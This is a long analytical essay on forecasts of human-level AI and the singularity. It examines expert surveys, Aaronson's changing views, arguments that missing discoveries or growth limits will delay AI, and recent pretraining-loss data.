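A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points, and the worst misses are in the tails. One respondent gave a milestone a 10% chance of taking more than 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 0.02%. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor, but when he refitted the data with curves that match all three answers exactly, the average hardly changed.

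The method also cannot represent the answer "never". Every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, so the method treats someone who thinks HLMI is impossible as expecting it extremely late. Some respondents may have meant "never" when they typed enormous numbers. When asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become 90% likely, respondents gave a mean answer of about 457,000 and a median of 50. Those who gave probabilities answered for no more than 50 years ahead, so the probabilities attributed to them for a century ahead come only from the curve.

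Averaging has a larger effect on the tail than fitting. Suppose five researchers give these chances of full automation:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 60% | 10% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 14% | 2% |
| Within 100 years | 100% | 100% | 95% | 60% | 5% | 72% | 95% |

The mean probability of waiting more than a century is 28%, and the median is 5%. The median describes a typical researcher. The mean is more useful to someone who considers each researcher equally likely to be right, because it keeps E's view in the forecast.

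Adamczewski prefers the median, though with very little confidence, and pools the answers about tasks and occupations:

| Question | How he combined the answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, with equal weight | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His date of 2110 for full automation differs slightly from the published 2116. One large group of researchers is almost certain that full automation will be possible by 2100 and another is almost certain that it won't, so the date of 2843 does not mean that a typical researcher expects to wait eight centuries.

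When opinion is split like this, a small change in the groups' sizes can move the average date a lot. If 55% of researchers were sure of arrival before 2080 and 45% were sure of arrival after 2300, the average curve would pass 50% before 2080, but if the percentages were reversed, it would do so after 2300. In the pooled data, about a quarter of researchers gave at most a 25% chance of arrival by 2103, and about a quarter were certain of arrival by then.

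### Why two similar questions differ by 69 years

The 2016 survey put full automation 75 years after HLMI, the 2022 survey 104 years and the 2023 survey 69 years. A consistent forecaster should not put them so far apart, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation too. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so a difference between the two groups of respondents can't explain the gap.

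Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but the questions differed in more than their definitions. Only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about full automation first estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of difficulties that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind.

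*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024 preprint) suggests two further explanations, based on tests of the questions. People may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". They may also have estimated when employers would replace workers, although the question was only about when machines could do the work. In either case, the 2116 date would partly be a forecast about robots or employers, and the 2047 date would be closer to a forecast about desk work.

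The jobs that respondents expected to be automated last are a reason to be cautious about 2116. They most often named computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, ahead of science with 77 and healthcare with 56, but AI has since advanced fastest in programming and mathematics. Respondents also estimated how far their own area had come towards human level since they joined it, much as Hanson had asked his colleagues to do. Extending that pace linearly gave a median wait of 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation.

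Readers seldom see the later date. Adamczewski checked 20 papers that cited the survey and found seven that reported either date. All seven gave the date for HLMI, but only one also gave the date for full automation. Someone who knows only the 2047 date could easily conclude that AI researchers don't expect a long wait, even though a differently worded question produced an estimate of 93 years.

### How far the tail has moved

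AI Impacts used almost the same questions each time, so its surveys show how opinion changed:

| Survey | HLMI, 50% chance by | Full automation, 50% chance by | Wait for full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 120 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 142 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 93 years |

In the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the average forecast gave better than even odds that full automation was more than a century away. In the 2023 survey, conducted about fourteen months after the previous one and after the release of ChatGPT, the odds fell slightly below even. The forecast changed so quickly that the expectation of a very long wait was not a settled professional opinion.

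Müller and Bostrom's 2012 and 2013 polls, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, let people answer "never". About 4% did when asked for the year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and about one in six did when asked for the year with a 90% chance. The median dates were 2040 and 2075. In 2023, people answering in the same format gave median waits of 20 and 50 years, or 2043 and 2073. The medians had barely moved in a decade, even though the 2023 target was harder, because Müller and Bostrom asked only about machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical person. A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues can't be used as a data point between the two because it changed the definition of HLMI, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) explains.

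AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024. Its summary is titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, so expected dates apparently kept moving earlier. These researchers expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty, but it did so in 2026.

### The 2026 panel and the missing fifth

The most recent large set of forecasts comes from the panel that the Forecasting Research Institute questioned in April and May 2026. Its median dates for AGI, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. Without that condition, the experts' probabilities are roughly a fifth lower:

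| AGI by | If it comes before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The median expert could have given at most the remaining 20% to AGI taking more than a century or never arriving. The true figure is probably lower, because some of that 20% covers the years from 2100 to 2126 and some covers the possibility that AGI arrives but most of the panel disputes it. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute has already had to correct one report that presented a forecast of what panel members would say as a plain probability.

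A median of 80% also means that at least half of the experts saw a chance of 20% or more that the panel would not agree on AGI this century. Having that doubt is very different from expecting to wait more than a century.

In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median date for AGI was 2081. Four years later, the experts' even-odds date without the condition was about 2057, or about 24 years earlier. This is a fairer comparison than the 31-year gap between 2081 and 2050, because the 2050 date depends on the condition. The 24-year change is still approximate, because the forecasters and the definition of AGI also changed.

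### Who answers

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* that this is normal or good for a survey of its size, and mentions a similar recent survey of AI researchers with a 4% response rate. To avoid attracting mainly people with strong views, AI Impacts paid respondents and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Enthusiasts therefore probably did not produce the early dates, but most of the dates came from people who had not thought extensively about the question.

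Some researchers refuse to take part in surveys because of their opinions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He objected that many of them took the perspective of people who fear that AI will destroy humanity. If such refusals are common among researchers who expect a long wait, the survey understates the probability that researchers put beyond a century.

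A rough upper limit on this effect is possible. A tiny informal poll suggested that opinions might explain 10% of refusals, which AI Impacts considers unlikely. Since 85% of those contacted didn't take part, these refusers would be 8.5% of everyone contacted. Suppose all of them were certain that HLMI is more than a century away, and everyone else gave that the same 17% chance as the respondents. The overall chance would then be

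0.085 × 100% + 0.915 × 17% ≈ 24%

Even this extreme assumption raises the tail only from about a sixth to about a quarter. Correcting for a known response bias would lower it. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond, and Grace and colleagues found that those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents.

The wording of the questions is a much bigger problem than the response rate. Replacing "tasks" with "occupations" moved the median by 69 years, and asking for probabilities instead of years doubled the wait for HLMI. Respondents also seem unaware of how widely they disagree, since only 10% thought their own date for HLMI differed a lot from the typical AI researcher's. The surveys therefore show that most researchers give HLMI a good chance of arriving this century and put a sizeable minority of the probability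 later. They are not precise enough to determine whether the chance of waiting more than a century is 10% or 25%.

### Counting the same doubt twice

Someone who multiplies a survey median because the experts might be wrong is often adding doubt that the experts have already expressed. The 2023 forecast for HLMI makes this easy to check, because a lognormal curve with a median of 24 years and σ = 1.5 matches its 10%, 20% and 80% dates to within about two years. On this curve, the chance of waiting more than a century is 17%. A multiplier stretches the whole curve:

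| Multiplier | Median date | Chance within 10 years of the survey | Chance of more than 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2047 | 28% | 17% |
| 2 | 2071 | 15% | 31% |
| 3 | 2095 | 9% | 41% |

The respondents already gave a 32% chance that HLMI would come after 2071 and a 23% chance that it would come after 2095. A reader who triples the wait raises that 23% to 50%, and so needs a reason to think the researchers gave too little weight to late dates. The average already includes the researchers who expect a very long wait and those who gave later dates because of the question format, so neither group provides such a reason.

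A bias shared by all the respondents would be a good reason to multiply their timelines, because averaging can't remove an error that everyone makes. But the scored forecasts from these surveys don't show a general bias towards early dates. The researchers surveyed in 2022 dated nine milestones too late and none too early, while the dates promised for cars and robots proved too early. Those results might support later dates for automating manual work, but not for automating mathematics or programming.

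The HLMI dates also exclude the risk that a major disruption will interrupt science, because respondents were told to assume that none would. A reader can therefore add that risk without counting it twice. If a reader sees a 15% chance that a war or a ban will prevent HLMI for the rest of the century, the chance of HLMI by 2047 falls from 50% to 42.5%, and the even-odds date moves to about 2057, which multiplies the wait by 1.4. Making the same adjustment to the date for full automation would risk counting disruption twice, because those respondents were not told to ignore it.

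Respondents were also supposed to give the year when machines could do the work, whether or not anyone used them. A saver who wants to know when AI will change the economy can reasonably extend the HLMI forecast to allow time for companies to adopt it. Some respondents may have already included that time in their forecasts for full automation.

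## Arguments that human-level AI needs discoveries nobody can schedule

Some researchers expect a long wait because they think today's methods won't lead to human-level AI, however far companies push them. They think someone must first discover something essential that AI still lacks, and nobody can say when that will happen. This argument doesn't depend on a measured pace of research, so it avoids the objections to straight-line estimates such as Hanson's. But the discovery could also come early.

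### Aaronson's case in 2008

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, made a well-known version of this argument in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), which he wrote after reading Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. He studies computational complexity, or how much time and memory computers need to solve problems. He has since publicly revised the argument.

His main reason was an analogy with P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. It is the most famous open question in his field. His fellow complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). A computer can easily check whether 300 given Facebook users are all friends with each other, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every group of 300.

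Aaronson said he chose not to spend his life on P versus NP because researchers couldn't yet answer far easier questions that had to come first. He thought the same was true of human-level AI. Mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but even the greatest of their predecessors couldn't have usefully predicted how long it would take.

He also thought that the further away a goal is, the more likely people are to discover that it was the wrong goal. He couldn't say what might make uploading a brain to a computer look misguided, but he doubted anyone could name a pre-1950 prediction about the twenty-first century that didn't now seem mostly quaint.

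At twelve, Aaronson tried to write a program that would pass the Turing test, but got stuck on making it understand questions. At Cornell he programmed robot footballers and learned more about passing a ball than about intelligence. He saw exciting progress in AI, but he rejected the idea that a field must either be failing or be on course to reach its ultimate goal within our lifetimes. If forced to guess, he wrote, he would say that human-level AI was a slog of "many more centuries or millennia".

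The essay gives two more reasons for not worrying about the singularity, but neither supports a particular date. Aaronson thought that enough clever people were already working on it. He also found the Doomsday Argument somewhat persuasive, according to which we would be surprisingly early members of the species if humanity had billions of years ahead of it.

Aaronson's guess of a long slog assumed there would be no "black swans", surprises that change the terms of the question. He called this "far from a safe assumption". He had restored a phrase about black swans from his first draft after a reader, Michael Vassar, objected that people had achieved only a few goals through centuries of steady progress and essentially none through millennia of it. Aaronson's guess was not a median, because it left out the events most likely to shorten the wait. Another critic, commenting on Overcoming Bias'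 *Aaronson on Singularity*, complained that he had not justified his timescale.

### Ignorance and evidence of difficulty

In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky replied that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far off. Astronomers know what it takes to make a star from hydrogen, so they can be fairly sure there is no clever shortcut, but nobody understood AI that well. He argued that an unsolved problem feels very hard whether the solution is five years away or a hundred.

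Aaronson answered that he was only offering a guess. He suspected that they really disagreed about Yudkowsky's phrase "AI's key". He saw AI as more like cancer or climate change, a problem with a million little keys, each opening a door to more locked doors. That would be evidence of difficulty rather than ignorance. Someone might find a single key next year, but nobody is likely to find a million by luck. William Newman, another reader, doubted that there were so many. From the number of genes that control the brain's layout, he guessed that a machine able to learn like a baby need be no more complicated than the Unix operating system. He expected the design to follow within a decade of affordable hardware, which meant human-level AI by about 2028.

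In a 2009 podcast with Yudkowsky, Aaronson said that his "uncertainty was in the exponent" and that AI might plausibly take thousands of years. Such uncertainty is reasonable, but it doesn't make the date late. Suppose someone in 2009 thought the wait could be anything from one year to 10,000, and spread the probability evenly over its logarithm. Half the probability would lie beyond a century, but a quarter would lie within ten years, and the chance of arrival by 2026 would be

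log₁₀(17) ÷ log₁₀(10,000) ≈ 31%

Ruling out waits shorter than ten years would reduce that chance to 8%. But this person has no evidence about AI that would justify ruling them out.

### Inventions that looked distant to their makers

Yudkowsky offered flight and atomic energy as examples of inventions that still looked remote when they were only a few years away. In 1901 Wilbur Wright was so discouraged by his glider tests that, by his own account, he predicted people would fly one day but not in his lifetime, even though he and his brother had just broken the distance record for gliding. In Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*, he confesses to having told Orville that "man would not fly for fifty years". Time's version gives the figure as a thousand years. The brothers flew in December 1903, a little over two years later, so the multiplier (the actual wait divided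 by the predicted wait) is about 0.05 for fifty years and 0.002 for a thousand. The larger figure may be an exaggeration, since the story seems to have grown as people retold it.

A *New York Times* editorial that IFLScience quotes was much further off. About two months before the flight, it put a working flying machine one to ten million years away, based on how long evolution might take to give a bird wings. The writer was not an aircraft builder, so the editorial is little evidence about experts. But its reasoning resembles Aaronson's remark that AI had some way to go before repeating the last billion years of evolution.

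In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power was talking "moonshine". He gave no date, and he was right about the method he had in mind, bombarding atoms with particles from outside. Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of a different method, a chain reaction in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split others. In early 1939, according to Szilard, Enrico Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction in uranium at about 10%. Fermi's team produced one in December 1942. His estimate may still have been sound, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

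Aaronson thought atomic energy was a poor example, because physicists in the 1930s had quickly seen what was feasible. In his view, they failed to foresee that the United States would enter the war and build the necessary factories.

People remember these stories because the inventions came so soon after someone had dismissed them. Controlled nuclear fusion, by contrast, has taken much longer than predicted. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would find a way to achieve it within two decades. It took 67 years, 3.4 times his estimate, for a laboratory to get more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, and that result was still far from a power station.

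The computer scientist Bill Gasarch has made both kinds of error in forecasting a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. He lists his successive forecasts in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). OpenAI published an AI's proof of the conjecture in October 2026.

| Forecast made | Proof expected | Realised multiplier |
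|---|---|---|
| 2006 | By 2011 | 4 |
| 2016 | By 2026 | 1 |
| January 2026 | In 10 to 20 years | 0.03 to 0.06, by Gasarch's count of seven months |

Anyone who had used the first forecast to correct the third would have expected the proof in 40 to 80 years.

### How Aaronson changed his mind

New Savanna's *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) reprints a July 2022 comment in which Aaronson wrote that he had "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution". He had known of the thesis, which he associated with Kurzweil, that human-level AI would emerge once computers matched the brain's processing power, but had considered it one of the stupidest he'd ever heard. He thought researchers would also need to work out how to use that power, which might take centuries or millennia.

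By December 2023, when Aaronson wrote *On being wrong about AI*, he thought he had been partly right. Nobody had found the revolutionary key that Yudkowsky seemed to expect. Progress had come from making neural networks larger, which had worked better than either of them expected. In 2014 Aaronson had even thought of training a chatbot on all the text on the internet, which turned out to be a large part of the answer, but he assumed that the experts had a good reason for not trying it.

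He decided that he had been wrong to place the burden of proof "only on those saying a dramatic change would happen". He concluded that people should never use radical ignorance as an excuse for assuming in practice that everything will stay much the same. The machine-learning researcher Misha Belkin commented that learning theory had made such progress look impossible with any foreseeable method. Belkin thought researchers had overestimated both how well they understood learning and how complex human intelligence is.

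In September 2025, Aaronson wrote that AI could get him unstuck on a proof but almost certainly couldn't write a whole correct paper (quoted in Willison, 2025). A year later, after AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, he wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that the singularity "has already started", though very unevenly. His example was that he still had to unload the dishwasher. He also said that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes and he had been wrong.

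Aaronson's test was whether he would have recognised the start of a singularity if someone had sent that month's news back twenty years. His standard in 2008 was stricter. He told a reader then that he meant overcoming death and misery, for example by uploading brains. Nobody has uploaded a brain, so his doubts about that may still prove right, and the later evidence counts mainly against his guess about human-level AI. His change of standard fits his 2008 claim that people redefine distant goals as they approach them.

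### An easier question falls

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The statement concerns two ways of calculating a single number from a square grid of numbers. Both add up products that take one entry from each row and column. The determinant gives some of the products a minus sign, and a fast method exists for calculating it. The permanent has no minus signs, and the proofs show that no comparably fast method exists that uses only addition and multiplication. Anthropic's proof gives a minimum of

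2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3))

operations for an *n* × *n* grid, where *c* is some positive constant. That grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, but much more slowly than the roughly 2ⁿ operations of the best known method.

The proofs bear most directly on Aaronson's argument about prerequisites. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), he notes that researchers had considered VP ≠ VNP a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, so it was the kind of easier question he had said must come first. It stayed open for more than forty years, until two companies' AIs answered it on the same day. A day later, OpenAI published a proof that multiplying two large *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*^2.25 steps and no fewer. Aaronson had not expected proving such a minimum to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that he felt for the first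 time that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far".

Fortnow disagrees. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), he explains that methods limited to addition and multiplication could be much weaker than ordinary computers, so the new technique doesn't extend to the harder question of P versus NP. He considers that problem "far out of reach for man or machine" and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. In December he wrote that using language models to attack it is like getting many cavemen to work together to reach the Moon, because too much has to be done on the way. Aaronson made the same argument in 2008, and it also supports his point that a field can make great progress without being near its goal.

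A reader of Fortnow's December post replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematical research in months. If so, Fortnow would have to be confident that human mathematicians would fail for hundreds of years. His own record is also a reason for caution. In 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, but he admits in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that less than five years later AI was finding the proofs itself.

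Unanswered prerequisite questions show that a lot of work remains, but how many years it takes depends on who does it. P versus NP is in one respect an easier target for AI than human-level AI is, because researchers have stated the problem exactly and a computer can check any proposed proof.

### What AI may still lack

In early 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is probably the best evidence that experts think something is missing, but the question was about current approaches, not about when AGI will arrive. A researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect someone to find a better method within five years. The AI researchers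 surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, so if most of them shared the AAAI respondents' doubts about scaling, many must have expected a solution within a few decades.

One candidate for the missing ability is continual learning. People get better at a job over months, but a language model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, normally stay fixed after release. The model can write notes and reread them, but the notes don't change its underlying skills. If engineers keep training it on new material, it may lose old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting that researchers have known about since the 1980s.

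Another candidate is generalisation, the ability to apply a few lessons to new situations. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a November 2025 interview that AI models generalise dramatically worse than people. He thought an important discovery was missing and that AI had returned to an age of research, in which new ideas matter more than scale. He still expected a system that learns as well as a person within about five to 20 years.

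A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten mentions a related claim, that AI is worse than people at creative research because it is bad at "hyperpolation", roughly the ability to generalise in directions that its data doesn't cover. Recent mathematics includes at least one counterexample. Mathematicians have long asked how many colours it takes to paint an infinite plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey showed that four are not enough, using a network of 1,581 points. Gasarch's *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (2026) explains that AI has since ruled out five with an entirely different approach, not by searching for a bigger network as he had first assumed. The AI proved that if any five-colour painting existed, a better-behaved one would exist too, and then that the better-behaved kind is impossible. Mathematicians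 had studied similar paintings before, but this use of them was new.

AI still fails at most hard problems. Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that the October release that included this proof contained solutions to 372 major problems, under 10% of those OpenAI gave its AI. A low success rate matters less when a company can try thousands of problems.

### From a missing discovery to a century

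How long the wait becomes depends on how many discoveries are missing and how often researchers make them. Suppose that human-level AI needs *n* discoveries, one after another, and that each takes τ years on average but comes at a random time. The chance of waiting more than a century is the chance of making fewer than *n* discoveries in that time:

P(wait > 100 years) = e^(−100/τ) × [1 + (100/τ) + (100/τ)²/2! + … + (100/τ)ⁿ⁻¹/(*n* − 1)!]

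| Average time per discovery | One needed | Three needed | Ten needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Almost 0% | 0.3% | 46% |
| 30 years | 4% | 35% | Almost 100% |
| 100 years | 37% | 92% | Almost 100% |

If only one discovery is missing, a wait of more than a century is more likely than not only if such a discovery takes more than 144 years on average. AI research is only seventy years old. Researchers popularised backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, in 1986, and introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Even if those were the only two discoveries of that importance, they came 31 years apart.

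The calculation also assumes that discoveries come at a steady pace. If AI halves the average time per discovery from 30 years to 15, the chance that three discoveries take more than a century falls from 35% to 4%. Another comment on Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that if AI needs a new paradigm, AI-driven research will find it. This assumes that AI can help with the discovery before it has the ability it is missing, which Fortnow doubts in the case of P versus NP.

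A sceptic who argues that human-level AI is more than a century away because a discovery is missing therefore needs evidence that either many separate discoveries are missing or such discoveries are extremely rare, and also that AI won't speed them up much. The AAAI survey provides no such evidence.

### Arguments that human-level AI cannot be built

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go further in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically well enough to predict their behaviour. Since a computer can run only what people can express mathematically, they conclude that no computer can ever match human intelligence.

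The conclusion depends on the assumption that a computer must model the brain accurately to match its abilities. Computers can simulate a realistic day of weather even though forecasters can't predict the weather on a particular day next year. Engineers also trained today's language models without an accurate model of the brain. In 1950, Alan Turing answered a similar objection, that the nervous system works continuously and a digital computer doesn't. He replied that a computer could still give answers that a questioner couldn't tell apart from those of a continuous machine. His reply shows that matching the brain's abilities doesn't require predicting a brain exactly, though it doesn't prove that computers can match people at everything.

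Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that creating human-like or human-level AI by learning from data is computationally intractable. They imagine an engineer who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes and use any learning method. She has to find a program, below some maximum size, that behaves like a person at least slightly more often than chance. They prove that a method guaranteed to do this efficiently could also efficiently solve problems that almost all experts think no efficient method can solve.

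Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof assumes, without justification, that the data could follow almost any pattern, including patterns designed to be hard to learn. Human behaviour follows particular patterns. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the patterns that real learning systems pick up most easily. Fortnow similarly writes that even if P ≠ NP, neural networks could work well on the problems people care about.

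The theorem also needs an unproved assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, though this is a small weakness. Aaronson puts the probability of P ≠ NP at 96%. He lowered it from 97% to 95% when AI refuted a related conjecture in October, then raised it a little after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP.

A reader who thinks either impossibility argument might be right can adjust a forecast as they would for a war or a ban that prevents human-level AI. For a lognormal forecast with a median of ten years and σ = 1, a 5% chance that human-level AI is impossible moves the even-odds date to 10.7 years, a 20% chance moves it to 13.8, and a 34% chance doubles it to 20.

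## Arguments that growth will meet limits outside the laboratory

Even if AI research needs no further breakthrough, a singularity could still be far away. Growth might level off, as it usually does. Shortages of chips, electricity or data might hold AI back, institutions might adapt slowly, and a war or a law could stop the work. Most of these arguments support a delay of years or decades. The wait would exceed a century only if there were a limit that nobody could overcome or an interruption lasting generations.

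### S-curves

The physicist Theodore Modis wrote one of the main replies to Kurzweil. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012), he argues that natural growth never stays exponential. It follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first but later bends and flattens. The simplest S-curve is the logistic:

X(t) = M ÷ (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ is the time when the curve reaches half that ceiling, and α sets the steepness. When the curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% higher, and Modis thinks most people could tell the two apart by then. He also thinks that anything below about a tenth of its final size is too small to affect society much. He estimates that American oil production, transistor counts and world population all began to matter at 7 to 13% of their ceilings. A technology that is already changing society can therefore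 grow at most 14-fold, which he considers too little for a singularity.

The argument depends on knowing where growth will level off, and Modis's forecasts show how hard that is. He expected transistor counts to grow at most another eightfold, when the newest Intel chip in his data had 3.1 billion transistors. David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives 114 billion for the best circuits of 2022. That is 37 times as many, or 18 times if the two joined pieces of silicon in that chip are counted separately. Modis also thought internet use had peaked at 72% of Americans and would level off at 33% outside the United States and Europe. More than nine in ten Americans and well over half of everyone else are now online.

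He was right that some exponential trends would fail. He calculated that if historical milestones kept speeding up exponentially, 2025 alone would contain more of them than the whole twentieth century, which did not happen. Thorstad gives an even clearer example. A 1960 model of world population, which was then growing faster and faster, implied that the population would be infinite by 2026, but it is a little over eight billion.

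But an S-curve seldom turns a short wait into a long one. METR's time horizon stands at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months. If it follows a logistic curve from now on, the wait for a 2,000-hour horizon depends on the ceiling:

| Ceiling | Wait for a 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 22 months |
| 4,000 hours | 26 months |
| 2,200 hours | 35 months |
| Below 2,000 hours | For ever |

Modis's 14-fold limit would stop the horizon from growing past 378 hours. His argument therefore supports either no singularity or a delay of about a year, and it gives almost no reason to expect a singularity in the 2100s.

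Kurzweil accepts that each technology's growth follows an S-curve, but he expects a new technology to take over when the old one's growth flattens. Modis replies that growth across the whole series must flatten too. He may be right, but nobody knows at what level it would flatten.

### When ideas get harder to find

Falling research productivity is a better argument for a long delay, because it slows growth even if growth has no upper limit. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further advance takes more work. Thorstad cites drug development as an example. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one.

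He also cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity in computer chips fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Transistor counts kept doubling about every two years only because the industry spent so much more on research. There were about 21.5 doublings in that time, so each needed about 14% more research effort than the last:

18^(1/21.5) ≈ 1.14

If research effort had stopped growing, each doubling would instead have taken 14% longer than the one before. If the first doubling took two years, ten doublings would take 39 years instead of 20, and twenty would take 191 years instead of 40.

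Research effort may not stay fixed if AI does the research. If each doubling of AI's abilities also raises the effective amount of research by 14%, the doublings stop getting slower, and if it raises research by more than that, they speed up. Software that runs AI twice as efficiently lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, an increase far above 14%. But those researchers also need computing power for experiments, and ideas in AI may run out faster than ideas in chip-making did.

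Thorstad replies that ideas get harder to find because of the nature of the problem, regardless of who works on it. He accepts that many models of an intelligence explosion already allow for this. The disagreement is over whether difficulty rises faster than AI's contribution to research. The history of chip development can't settle that, because people did the research.

### Thorstad's other objections

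Thorstad is willing to grant human-level AI for the sake of argument, but he doubts that self-improving machines will become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. Exponential growth of 2% a year takes almost 350 years to produce a thousandfold increase, and doubling every two years still takes 20. In a model that Nick Bostrom published in 2014, the growth rate itself rises, and the thousandfold increase takes less than 18 months.

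Thorstad thinks the claim that there will be an intelligence explosion is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. That is a reason to start with a low probability, but it doesn't help estimate how late an explosion would be.

His next objection concerns bottlenecks. If AI makes a share *p* of the research *s* times as fast and the rest stays as slow as before, the overall speed-up is

1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

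If nine tenths of the work is sped up, the whole can never go more than ten times as fast as before, however large *s* becomes. This limit would rule out Bostrom's explosion. It would still let researchers do a century's work in ten years, so it is a poor argument for a wait of more than a century.

Thorstad also points to physical and financial limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they draw too much power, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. These limits could slow AI considerably, but they can't rule out human-level intelligence, because the human brain achieves it on about 20 watts.

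Thorstad's last objection is that ability grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in players' ratings. But the rating scale understates these gains. Every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating means exponential growth in odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of intelligence that consistently grows exponentially. METR's time horizon has grown exponentially since 2019, though it covers a narrow set of tasks and computing power also grew exponentially over that period.

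### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026, new data made it harder to argue that AI progress is already levelling off. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word or fragment that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction.

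*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, fell by about 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second.

Before 2026, the same record looked like the top of an S-curve. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Progress in that period came mostly from later stages of training, including reinforcement learning. Anyone who had concluded that pretraining was finished would have been wrong within months. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, also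 reads the data as evidence against a plateau.

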